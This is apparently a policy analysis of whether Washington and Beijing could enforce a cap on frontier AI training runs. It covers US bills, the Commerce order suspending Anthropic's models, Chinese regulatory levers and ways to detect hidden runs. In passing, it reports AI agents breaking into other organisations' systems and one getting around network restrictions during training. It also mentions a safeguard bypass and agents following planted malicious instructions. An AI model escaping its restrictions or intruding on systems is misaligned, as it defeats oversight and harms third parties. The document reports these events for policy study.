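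Informal pressure has been more effective. A Utah bill, HB 286, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. A House committee had backed the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

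### Bills before Congress

Congress could settle most of these questions with one statute. Three pending bills would give federal officials some power to stop a lab.

| Bill | Introduced | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Covers developers of models above 10^26 operations. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
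| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | Requires labs to be able to shut their systems down. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Pauses advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, and bans the release of superintelligence |

As described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of these and other proposals, the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would cover a model that a lab never sells. But a training run that exceeded an agreed cap by 10% would hardly count as an imminent catastrophe, so the secretary might have no grounds to act. The superintelligence bill would suit a restraint pledge better. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, it would apply to systems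 trained with more than 10^25 operations and carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Criminal penalties would also make it easier to get a warrant to search a suspected site.

It is uncertain whether any of them can pass. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in September, with Trump opposed to regulation. The midterm elections have since changed the makeup of Congress. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, is rewriting the bill to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her new version would let states keep stricter laws, whereas the original would have overridden many of them. Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed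 to support the new version.

Even these majorities are too small to override a veto, which takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 voted, at least 11 Republicans would have to join all the Democrats. The restrictions most likely to pass before January concern sales of American chips to China and would not limit what American labs train.

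Trump opposed global AI rules at the Shenzhen summit, but he also said that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, and the Chinese foreign ministry said he called for cooperation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His position is mainly evidence about whether he would make a pledge, not whether he could enforce one. It still matters for enforcement because a White House that opposes AI rules is unlikely to ask Congress for the powers a later president would need.

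### The letter that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models within hours, without any new law. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of one of them, Fable 5, that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

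Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June. From then on, the company needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5. The requirement covered even foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

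Anthropic obeyed although it thought the order was wrong. It wrote in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It added that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases if applied to the whole industry. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

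Commerce and Anthropic settled the matter by negotiation. On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the first letter. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

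OpenAI complied without needing a letter. It delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first gave the model to a small group of vetted partners, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

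These cases are the best evidence that Washington can make its labs comply. One lab gave up its best products for almost three weeks while disputing the reason, and another held back a launch without being ordered to. But neither lost anything for long, and both could expect to get their models back by cooperating. A cap that lasted for years would harm a lab far more and give its lawyers much more reason to test the government's authority.

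### Whether the same tool could stop a training run

That authority is uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because the item might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China or Russia. Commerce has regularly sent companies similar letters about chips, but it had never before treated an AI model as the controlled item, or access to one as an export.

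Fable 5's users send it questions and receive answers without seeing the model's parameters or code. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Its strongest argument for treating access to Fable 5 as an export is probably that access gives away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this argument, noting that export rules do not restrict showing foreigners in the United States a program's compiled code, even though an expert can sometimes work out the original source code from it.

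Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, nevertheless thought the government had at least a "facially plausible" legal framework, according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). No court has decided who is right. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down but dropped the case when access returned.

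Even if Commerce's reading is correct, an export order is poorly suited to enforcing a training cap, because it controls who may have access to a model rather than whether the model may be created. A lab could train a forbidden model in an American data centre, with American staff, and use it only inside the company without exporting anything.

Commerce could still make such a run difficult. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, and giving them a model's parameters probably counts as an export under the existing rules. Commerce could therefore require a licence for their work on the run and refuse it. It could also stop the lab from offering its other models to foreign customers. But the department would have to justify both measures by the risk of the technology reaching a foreign military, which would be awkward if the government's real aim was to keep a promise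 to China.

The June episode also depended on a tip from Amazon about a model already on sale. Commerce would be less likely to get such a tip about a model a lab kept internal.

### Other federal powers

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Congress must periodically renew, lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of other business and allocate materials and services for national defence. President Biden used it to require labs to report large training runs. A president might try to use it to claim the computing capacity that an over-cap run needed. That would stretch a law meant to support production, and a lab would surely sue.

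Sanctions law may not reach a purely domestic training run. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows a president who has declared an emergency to block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, and such a run may involve none. The act also exempts "informational materials", an exception that would have made it a weaker basis for the June order than export law, according to the Harvard Law Review.

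The government can also punish a lab by withdrawing its business. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over how the military could use its models, and the administration told federal agencies to stop using them. Anthropic sued instead of giving in. Losing federal business can hurt a lab, but one with enough private customers can accept the loss.

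Agency investigations work more slowly. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can demand internal documents and sue companies for deceiving the public. If a lab broke a public promise to observe a cap, the commission might call that deception, but such a case can easily outlast a 29-day training run. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Congressional subpoenas, which the new Democratic majorities have promised to use freely, would help mainly by exposing a breach.

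### The White House accord

The administration's own answer to AI risk is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

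The one-page text contains four commitments:

- controls inside the company that monitor what its models can do and keep them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the reports

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It names no common auditor and sets no standard test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted, so each company can choose who examines it and how. It also sets no limit on the size of the models labs can train. A president could ask the companies to add a cap, and the text allows for its measures to become law later. Until then, a company that broke its commitments would risk embarrassment and the president's anger.

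Fear of angering the president may be a strong reason for labs to comply, since they want government contracts, export licences and permits for data centres. But it is a poor basis for a promise to Beijing, because it depends on what the current president wants, which can change from week to week.

### If a lab goes to court

A lab that refused a cap would probably ask a judge in the first few weeks to suspend it until the case was decided. If the judge agreed, the lab could lawfully finish its training run before any final ruling, and Beijing would see a breach that Washington could not stop. If the judge declined, the cap would stay in force during the case, even if it was later ruled unlawful.

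The lab's simplest argument would be that no statute authorises the order. It might also claim that the order violates its right to free speech under the First Amendment. Anthropic has already made a First Amendment claim against the Pentagon, arguing mainly that the government retaliated against it for speaking about AI safety and responsible use (Özden, 2026, *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*). In June, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined the Cato Institute and three other organisations in filing *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of the company. The designation was then four months old, and the case was still going on.

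A lab would find it hard to claim retaliation over a cap that applied to every lab. It could argue instead that writing and training a model is expression. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But courts usually give the government more room to regulate when a rule has nothing to do with what anyone says. A cap on arithmetic operations would apply in the same way whatever views the model's answers expressed, so I expect it would survive a legal challenge better than a rule about those answers.

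The June letter would be easier to attack on these grounds because it named a single company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reported speculation that the administration had singled Anthropic out because of the Pentagon dispute. According to S&P Global (2026), Commerce sent the letter without consulting other agencies, and an official told Congress that no such review was required. Acting alone lets a department respond quickly in an emergency, but it may also lead a judge to suspect that the order is arbitrary.

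A cap upheld in court could still be undone. Biden's reporting requirement lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it. In May 2025, Commerce dropped another Biden rule, which would have put export controls on the parameters of advanced models, two days before it was due to take effect. The next president could abandon any pledge that rests on executive orders after taking office in January 2029, and Trump could do so sooner. A statute would be harder to undo, though the United States has left even ratified treaties.

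### Whether labs would restrain themselves

A government needs little power over labs that already want to comply. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published safety rules, Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that promise in a new version in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

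The labs did pause later that year, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got around network restrictions during training, OpenAI paused all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and internal work in which those models used tools. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

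These pauses show that a lab can stop expensive work quickly when its managers want to, so a claim that stopping is technically impossible would be hard to believe. They are weaker evidence that labs would keep to a cap. Each company was reacting to its own accidents and decided for itself what to stop and when it was safe to resume. A cap would have to hold even when nothing had gone wrong and a larger model looked safe and profitable.

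The cap would also have to hold at every lab. If five labs could exceed it and each were 90 per cent likely to comply, the chance that all five complied would be 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent, assuming their decisions were independent. But the decisions would affect one another. A lab that saw a competitor pull ahead would be more tempted to follow, and Anthropic made that reasoning explicit in its February change.

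The same reasoning suggests that a law would not only punish unwilling labs but also help those that would pause if their competitors did. These labs cannot bind their competitors, but Congress could bind all American labs at once. It could not bind Chinese labs, so a lab worried about falling behind DeepSeek would still want to know whether Beijing was enforcing its side.

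## Whether Beijing can make its labs comply

Beijing could probably make a lab such as DeepSeek comply with a cap on training. Chinese officials can block a product's release, stop a founder from leaving the country or deny a company chips, and the company has little hope of stopping them in court. But so far they have used these powers mainly to control what companies sell and to whom, and a training cap would apply to work that no customer sees.

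### The levers

Beijing's best documented means of making labs comply is its control over product releases. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of swaying public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Asia Society calls this filing system the primary clearance mechanism for such services. The assessment mostly concerns the content of a model's answers. A 2024 technical standard requires developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and the model to give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of those sampled. The result does not depend on the model's size or training compute.

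The Communist Party also operates inside companies. Its constitution provides for a party cell wherever at least three members work, and company law requires firms to support the cell's activities. In a private company the cell has no legal power to direct the business, so its influence depends on who its members are and how seriously managers take them. In some firms the state also owns a small stake with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats.

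Officials can put pressure on individuals too. The law on leaving and entering China lets the authorities stop citizens who might endanger national security from going abroad. Often a warning is enough. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had advised leading AI researchers and founders not to visit the United States.

Foreign deals need approval if they affect national security. Beijing has gone further with Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, which reportedly need the government's consent to accept American capital, according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. The state also set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan in 2025, and the city of Beijing gives developers vouchers for computing time.

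| Lever | What it rests on | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and security assessment | Published rules | Only indirectly, by blocking release |
| Party cells | Party constitution and company law, but mostly informal influence | If the cell knows of the run and managers listen |
| State shareholdings | Share agreements | Where the state has a veto or enough votes |
| Travel limits | Published law and verbal advice | By pressure on the people in charge |
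| Approval of foreign deals | Published review rules and unpublished directives | No, though it can cut off foreign money |
| State compute, funding and chip imports | Programme terms, licences and verbal guidance | Yes, if the lab depends on them |

Beijing's most direct ways of intervening in a training run are also its least formal. An official who wanted to stop one would probably summon the lab's managers to a meeting. That could work within a day, but it would leave no text or court record for outsiders to read.

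### The rules on human-like AI

On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. From 15 July, providers had to warn against excessive use and step in when users showed signs of addiction, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. They could no longer offer minors a virtual partner.

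The companies complied on time. On 3 July, ByteDance told users of Doubao, its chatbot with more than 300 million monthly users, that its customisable agents would go offline on the 15th. Alibaba announced the next day that Qwen would disable human-like agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July, according to Chen's *Are we human?* (2026). Tencent had already acted on Yuanbao in June. Outsiders could easily check compliance because the rules were public and any user could see that the agents were gone.

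Qwen seems to have done more than the rules required, since they exempt workplace assistants and research tools that involve no sustained emotional interaction. A company that shuts down a whole feature to avoid arguing over which uses are covered is probably afraid of its regulator. There may also have been commercial reasons. Doubao's notice mentioned only "product function adjustments", and an industry observer quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) thought the platforms might also want to spend less on features that earned little. ByteDance did not leave the business altogether, since the notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*.

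The regulator had also made compliance easier. The December 2025 draft covered all human-like AI and required staff to take over a conversation in emergencies, such as when a user talked of suicide. The final text covered only continuous emotional interaction and replaced the takeover with a looser duty to intervene, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. The case therefore shows that big Chinese companies quickly obey a public rule when violations would be obvious and compliance costs them little. A training cap would be expensive to follow and much easier to break unnoticed.

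### The Manus sale

The start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It moved to Singapore in 2025, and Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion. Chinese agencies began reviewing the deal in January and in March barred two of the co-founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. In late April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the completed purchase.

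Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (NPR, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). A person briefed on the NDRC's thinking told the Financial Times that the order was more of a warning against similar deals, because a completed purchase is hard to reverse. Meta reversed the purchase anyway, and by 12 June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). On 11 August Manus told users that it was returning to independent operation and would delete some of the data they had created since the sale (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

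In this case, Beijing imposed a loss on an American company and on founders who had tried to leave its jurisdiction. Its hold over the two men in China probably helped. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, said the lesson for other founders was that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Outsiders know the outline of the case because the NDRC published its decision and the two companies operated abroad, where they had users and investors to inform. Outsiders know much less about what officials told the founders.

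The timing is less reassuring for anyone relying on a cap. Officials acted after the sale had closed, and the unwinding took more than three months from the order. A forbidden training run would be harder to undo than Meta's purchase of a company, because the lab would still have the model, and even if it promised to delete the parameters, somebody might have kept a copy.

### The instructions on Nvidia's H200

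The third case is the closest to training, because it concerned the chips labs use to train models. In early January 2026, as Washington was opening the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Chinese officials told companies to pause purchases of the chip. A week later they summoned technology firms and told them not to buy it unless necessary. Customs officers were told not to let it in, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*. One Reuters source called the orders "basically a ban for now".

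Officials gave no reasons and did not define "necessary". The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) suggested that they were vague on purpose, so that they could relax the policy if Chinese models fell too far behind. They relaxed it in July. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others could now apply to buy a limited number of H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million, worth about $54 billion at the reported price. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a training bottleneck temporarily without giving up on self-sufficiency in chips.

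The first deliveries arrived in August, under import licences granted case by case (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). If the reports are right, companies went without chips they badly wanted for seven months because officials had told them to. This is better evidence of control than the removal of some chatbot companions, but it is harder to confirm because nobody published the instructions, most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources, and American licence conditions held back sales during the same months.

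Import licences also cover only the chips that pass through customs. DeepSeek reportedly obtained Nvidia chips through large-scale smuggling. That would have broken American rules rather than Chinese ones, but it suggests that a lab can acquire compute without applying to Beijing. James also reported that Washington had licensed up to 100,000 H200s each to ByteDance and Tencent, which had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Chinese inspectors would find those chips harder to check than chips in a Guizhou data centre.

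This lever has since become much weaker. Nvidia said on 17 November that it would stop selling H200s to China, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (*NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200*, 2026). Officials can still decide who gets the best Chinese chips, which gives them considerable power over labs as long as good training chips are scarce. That power will shrink as Chinese factories make more of these chips.

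### Quiet years and crackdowns

Beijing was paying attention in all three cases, but during a cap that lasted for years its attention would come and go. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes in *High Wire* (2024) how Chinese regulation of technology companies swings between lax and harsh. When the leadership wants growth, agencies leave companies alone and problems accumulate. When the leaders show displeasure, agencies compete to look tough and tend to go too far. This scares investors and slows growth, so officials ease off again.

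Her main example is the crackdown on internet companies that began in late 2020. Regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company, ten days after its founder Jack Ma criticised them in a speech. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York in June 2021, although the CAC had reportedly urged it to wait. Within days the regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and a year later it fined the company about $1.2 billion. That punishment would frighten any lab thinking of ignoring an official hint, but the CAC's reported warning did not stop Didi from listing.

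Concordia AI came to a similar view of AI regulation. Its *State of AI Safety in China* report for 2025 described enforcement by the CAC and the science ministry as selective, uneven campaigns that follow state and party priorities. In June 2025, for example, the CAC said the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 products. That is a lot of enforcement in a short time, but it also means thousands of offending products had been on the market until the campaign started.

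Zhang's account implies that labs would be most likely to comply with a pledge soon after Xi signed it, when every agency knew that he cared about it. A lab might wait two years and then risk breaking it.

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is a useful comparison, since mining, like AI training, takes large numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from over 40 per cent that spring to zero in July, then was back above 20 per cent by September. The centre suspected that many miners had never stopped and had only temporarily disguised their location. But miners can spread their machines over many small sites. A frontier lab would find that much harder, because the chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly. It would probably need a big data centre, which officials would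 notice if they were looking.

Whether they would look depends partly on which officials are responsible. Asia Society describes China's system of AI governance as "fragmented by design", with agencies that pursue overlapping agendas and check one another's authority. The CAC has authority over content and algorithms, the industry ministry over technical standards, the NDRC over data centres and the police over network security. None of them specialises in assessing the risks of frontier models, and Chinese testers do not appear to work as closely with labs as their American counterparts do. Companies sometimes resist even the central government. The National Data Administration reportedly met opposition when it tried to take stock of the data that firms hold.

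Local governments have their own reasons to be lenient with labs, which bring investment and prestige. Cities compete for AI developers with subsidies, as Lawfare noted. During the clean-air drive of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry, and in the same decade factories in eastern China were making the banned gas CFC-11. Pollution enforcement improved when Beijing sent its own inspectors. Beijing could also send inspectors to data centres, which are far fewer than smokestacks, but only if it wanted to know what they would find.

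Central government officials also want AI to grow. A speaker on the Sinica Podcast described the state as balancing the competitiveness of Chinese models against cyber risks and controllability. Companies know this and lobby accordingly. In 2023 officials drafted a rule that would have required all training data to comply with the government's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". The rule never took effect in that form. It would have set Chinese companies back by months, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. A cap on training would delay them for longer than that rule would have.

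This record of uneven enforcement makes it more believable, despite Beijing's reputation for control, that a Chinese lab that broke a cap acted alone or with a local mayor's help.

### What applies inside a lab

No published Chinese rule now limits how much compute a lab may use to train a model. The 2023 generative AI rules expressly exclude companies and institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A lab could therefore train a model of any size and use it only internally without ever filing anything with the CAC.

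The closest thing to a rule on work inside the lab is a set of ethics review measures that the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued in April 2026. Universities, institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before they go ahead, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. An earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that phrase. Even so, a company's committee reviews that company's own projects. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces this approach to 2023 rules built on self-review by institutions. The committees currently have no numerical cap to apply, but if Beijing agreed to one, it could tell them to reject any project above it.

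In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed a threshold for export controls on AI. Companies would need a licence to transfer the core technology of certain large models abroad. The draft covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations, models with at least 2 trillion parameters and models that rank among the world's top ten, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It would not cover technology that is already public, such as the published parameters of open-weight models. The commerce ministry's aim is to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

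Like the American order against Fable 5, the draft would not apply to a lab that kept its model in its home country. It could still help with enforcement, because companies must already register exports of the listed technologies while the final list is pending, and the ministry will learn which of them have models that large. The exact scope of the registration duty was unsettled when Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) appeared on 20 November.

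Other documents deal with development but are not binding. In May 2026, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published ethics and safety guidelines on how companies develop and use AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster classes them as guidance rather than statutory requirements. Several Chinese developers have also signed voluntary safety commitments (AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*). Legal scholars have proposed three competing versions of a general AI law, but articles in state media argued in April that it was too early for one.

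Beijing could fill the gap much faster than Washington. In 2023, the CAC turned its draft on generative AI into a final rule in only three months, without a legislative vote. Checking compliance would be harder. Someone would have to read the labs' training records, compare them with power use and chip deliveries, and report violations by a favoured company to people who might not want to hear about them.

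A cap of 10^26 operations would not test Beijing's control over its labs at first. ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, put the largest training runs behind released Chinese models at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the cap. Chinese labs would comply as long as they lacked the chips to exceed it, and Washington could easily mistake this for enforcement. A better test would be a limit that some lab could exceed and wanted to. The July rules on chatbots came closer to such a test than this cap would.

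### Orders to stop and orders to continue

Nearly every power Beijing could use to stop a Chinese lab could also help the lab continue in secret. A state director on the board can veto a training run or make sure that only trusted managers hear of it. Travel limits stop a defiant founder from leaving the country, but they also keep an engineer troubled by the work away from foreign reporters. Officials who allocate chips can withhold them from one lab and supply another that is on no public list. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep what they learn of it secret, so a lab ordered to help could hardly refuse in public.

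Better Chinese enforcement would therefore do little for Washington in the earlier invented comparison of the two countries. If enforcement rose from 95 to 100 per cent, the chance of a breach would fall only from 24 to 20 per cent, because the remaining 20 per cent is the chance that the government itself chooses a breach.

The military could also arrange a run that exceeded the cap without telling civilian regulators, who might then assure Washington in good faith that no such run was taking place. It follows commercial AI through its own science and technology commission, whose local teams connect military users with companies, according to Asia Society. The foreign ministry, which represents China in international talks on AI, has no power to direct the military.

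Washington would have trouble telling whether Beijing had ordered a lab to stop or to continue, because Chinese officials might give either order in person and put nothing in writing. The H200 instructions reached the press within days, but officials had given them to many companies at once, with billions of dollars in chip orders at stake. An instruction to a single lab would reach far fewer people, all of them in China and with much more to fear from talking.

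## Whether cheating in China would come to light

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a Chinese AI model once its developer has published it, but much less about one that stays inside the lab. A lab that had broken a cap could keep the model to itself. The US government would then have to rely on indirect evidence, such as satellite images and procurement notices, or on somebody in China willing to talk.

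### What a published model gives away

Most Chinese labs publish the code and parameters of their models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress. By March, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Labs even publish some of their best work. Moonshot AI released the parameters of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing the model on 16 July 2026, although independent measures put it within one generation of the American frontier (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*).

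Anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight model without asking the lab. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models. It reported that agents built on the most secure one were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

A published model also helps outsiders estimate how much training it received. A common rule of thumb is:

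training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are those the model uses for each token, a word or piece of a word. Outsiders can count them in the published files, but only the lab knows how many tokens it trained on. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. It also reported 2.8 million chip-hours, so each chip would have performed about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second, which is believable for the chips it said it had used. A lab that lied about the tokens would have to adjust the chip-hours to match.

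A published model could therefore reveal that its developer had gone far over a compute cap. A model with 100 billion active parameters reaches 10^26 operations after training on about 167 trillion tokens, so a lab that reported using 300 trillion would be disclosing that it had exceeded a cap set at that level. But an estimate based on parameters and tokens covers only the final training run. DeepSeek said its V3 figures left out earlier research and experiments.

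A careful cheater could train a forbidden model in secret, use its answers to train a smaller model within the cap, and publish only the smaller one. Outsiders might notice that the smaller model was surprisingly good, but better training methods could also explain that.

### Buildings, chips and paperwork

Training a secret model would still take money, chips, electricity and a data center. Stock market filings disclose some of the spending. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* described the filings of Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese labs, as a new source of information on how developers present their safety work. Compute spending that matched no announced model might point to a hidden training run. However, companies publish their accounts months after the spending, and one the size of Alibaba could hide the cost of a single run among its other expenses.

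Procurement notices and other public records could point to a military project or an undeclared site. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the Chinese military's procurement records. The next month, Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to uncover plans for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in desert data centres, mostly in Xinjiang. However, a plan to buy chips doesn't prove that anyone obtained them, and the most sensitive purchases are unlikely to appear in public tenders. Beijing can also restrict access to such records. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that China had limited foreigners' access to some commercial databases, partly because American think tanks had used public records to study its military.

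Satellite images are harder to block. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling (an assumed figure), a cluster of 100,000 draws 150 megawatts. It would need large cooling equipment and a substantial power connection, which could reveal an undeclared data centre to analysts studying the images. The images are much weaker evidence of how a declared data centre is being used, because a building full of chips looks much the same whether the chips are used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

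Trade data help estimate how many chips a lab could have. As CFR's *New AI Chip Export Policy China Strategically Incoherent and Unenforceable* explained, the US rule that allowed sales to China limited exports of each chip to half the number shipped to American customers. Enforcing that limit required a count, so Washington should know roughly how many chips China bought legally. It has no similar count of smuggled or Chinese-made chips, and Nvidia's withdrawal makes the Chinese-made ones more important. Even a complete count would show only that a lab had enough chips to break a cap.

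Intelligence agencies might find the training run itself. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a forthcoming model on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. If the official was right, the American government knew how a Chinese lab had trained a model before its release. The public could not check the claim, and nobody outside the agencies knows how many runs they have missed.

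### How Chinese and American labs score on disclosure

Two indices compare what labs in both countries disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues published the latest edition of one, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in December 2025. They scored 13 companies on 100 questions, with a point for each adequate disclosure. They asked companies to report on themselves, and collected the information for six that did not, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic.

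The other index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades safety practices more broadly. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. The overall score is an average on the American grade scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Developer | Transparency Index, out of 100 | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, information sharing |
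|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 46 | C+ (2.66) | B+ |
| Google (US) | 41 | C (2.01) | B- |
| OpenAI (US) | 35 | C (2.28) | B- |
| Meta (US) | 31 | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
| xAI (US) | 14 | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 32 | F (0.47) | D- |
| Alibaba (China) | 26 | D- (0.87) | D |
| Z.ai (China) | not scored | D- (0.88) | D |

The two countries' labs score similarly on the Transparency Index, with the five American labs in the table averaging 33 points and the two Chinese labs 29. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) attributes the US companies' higher average to questions about how people use a model, what effects it has and who is accountable for it. The answers to those questions would not reveal an oversized training run.

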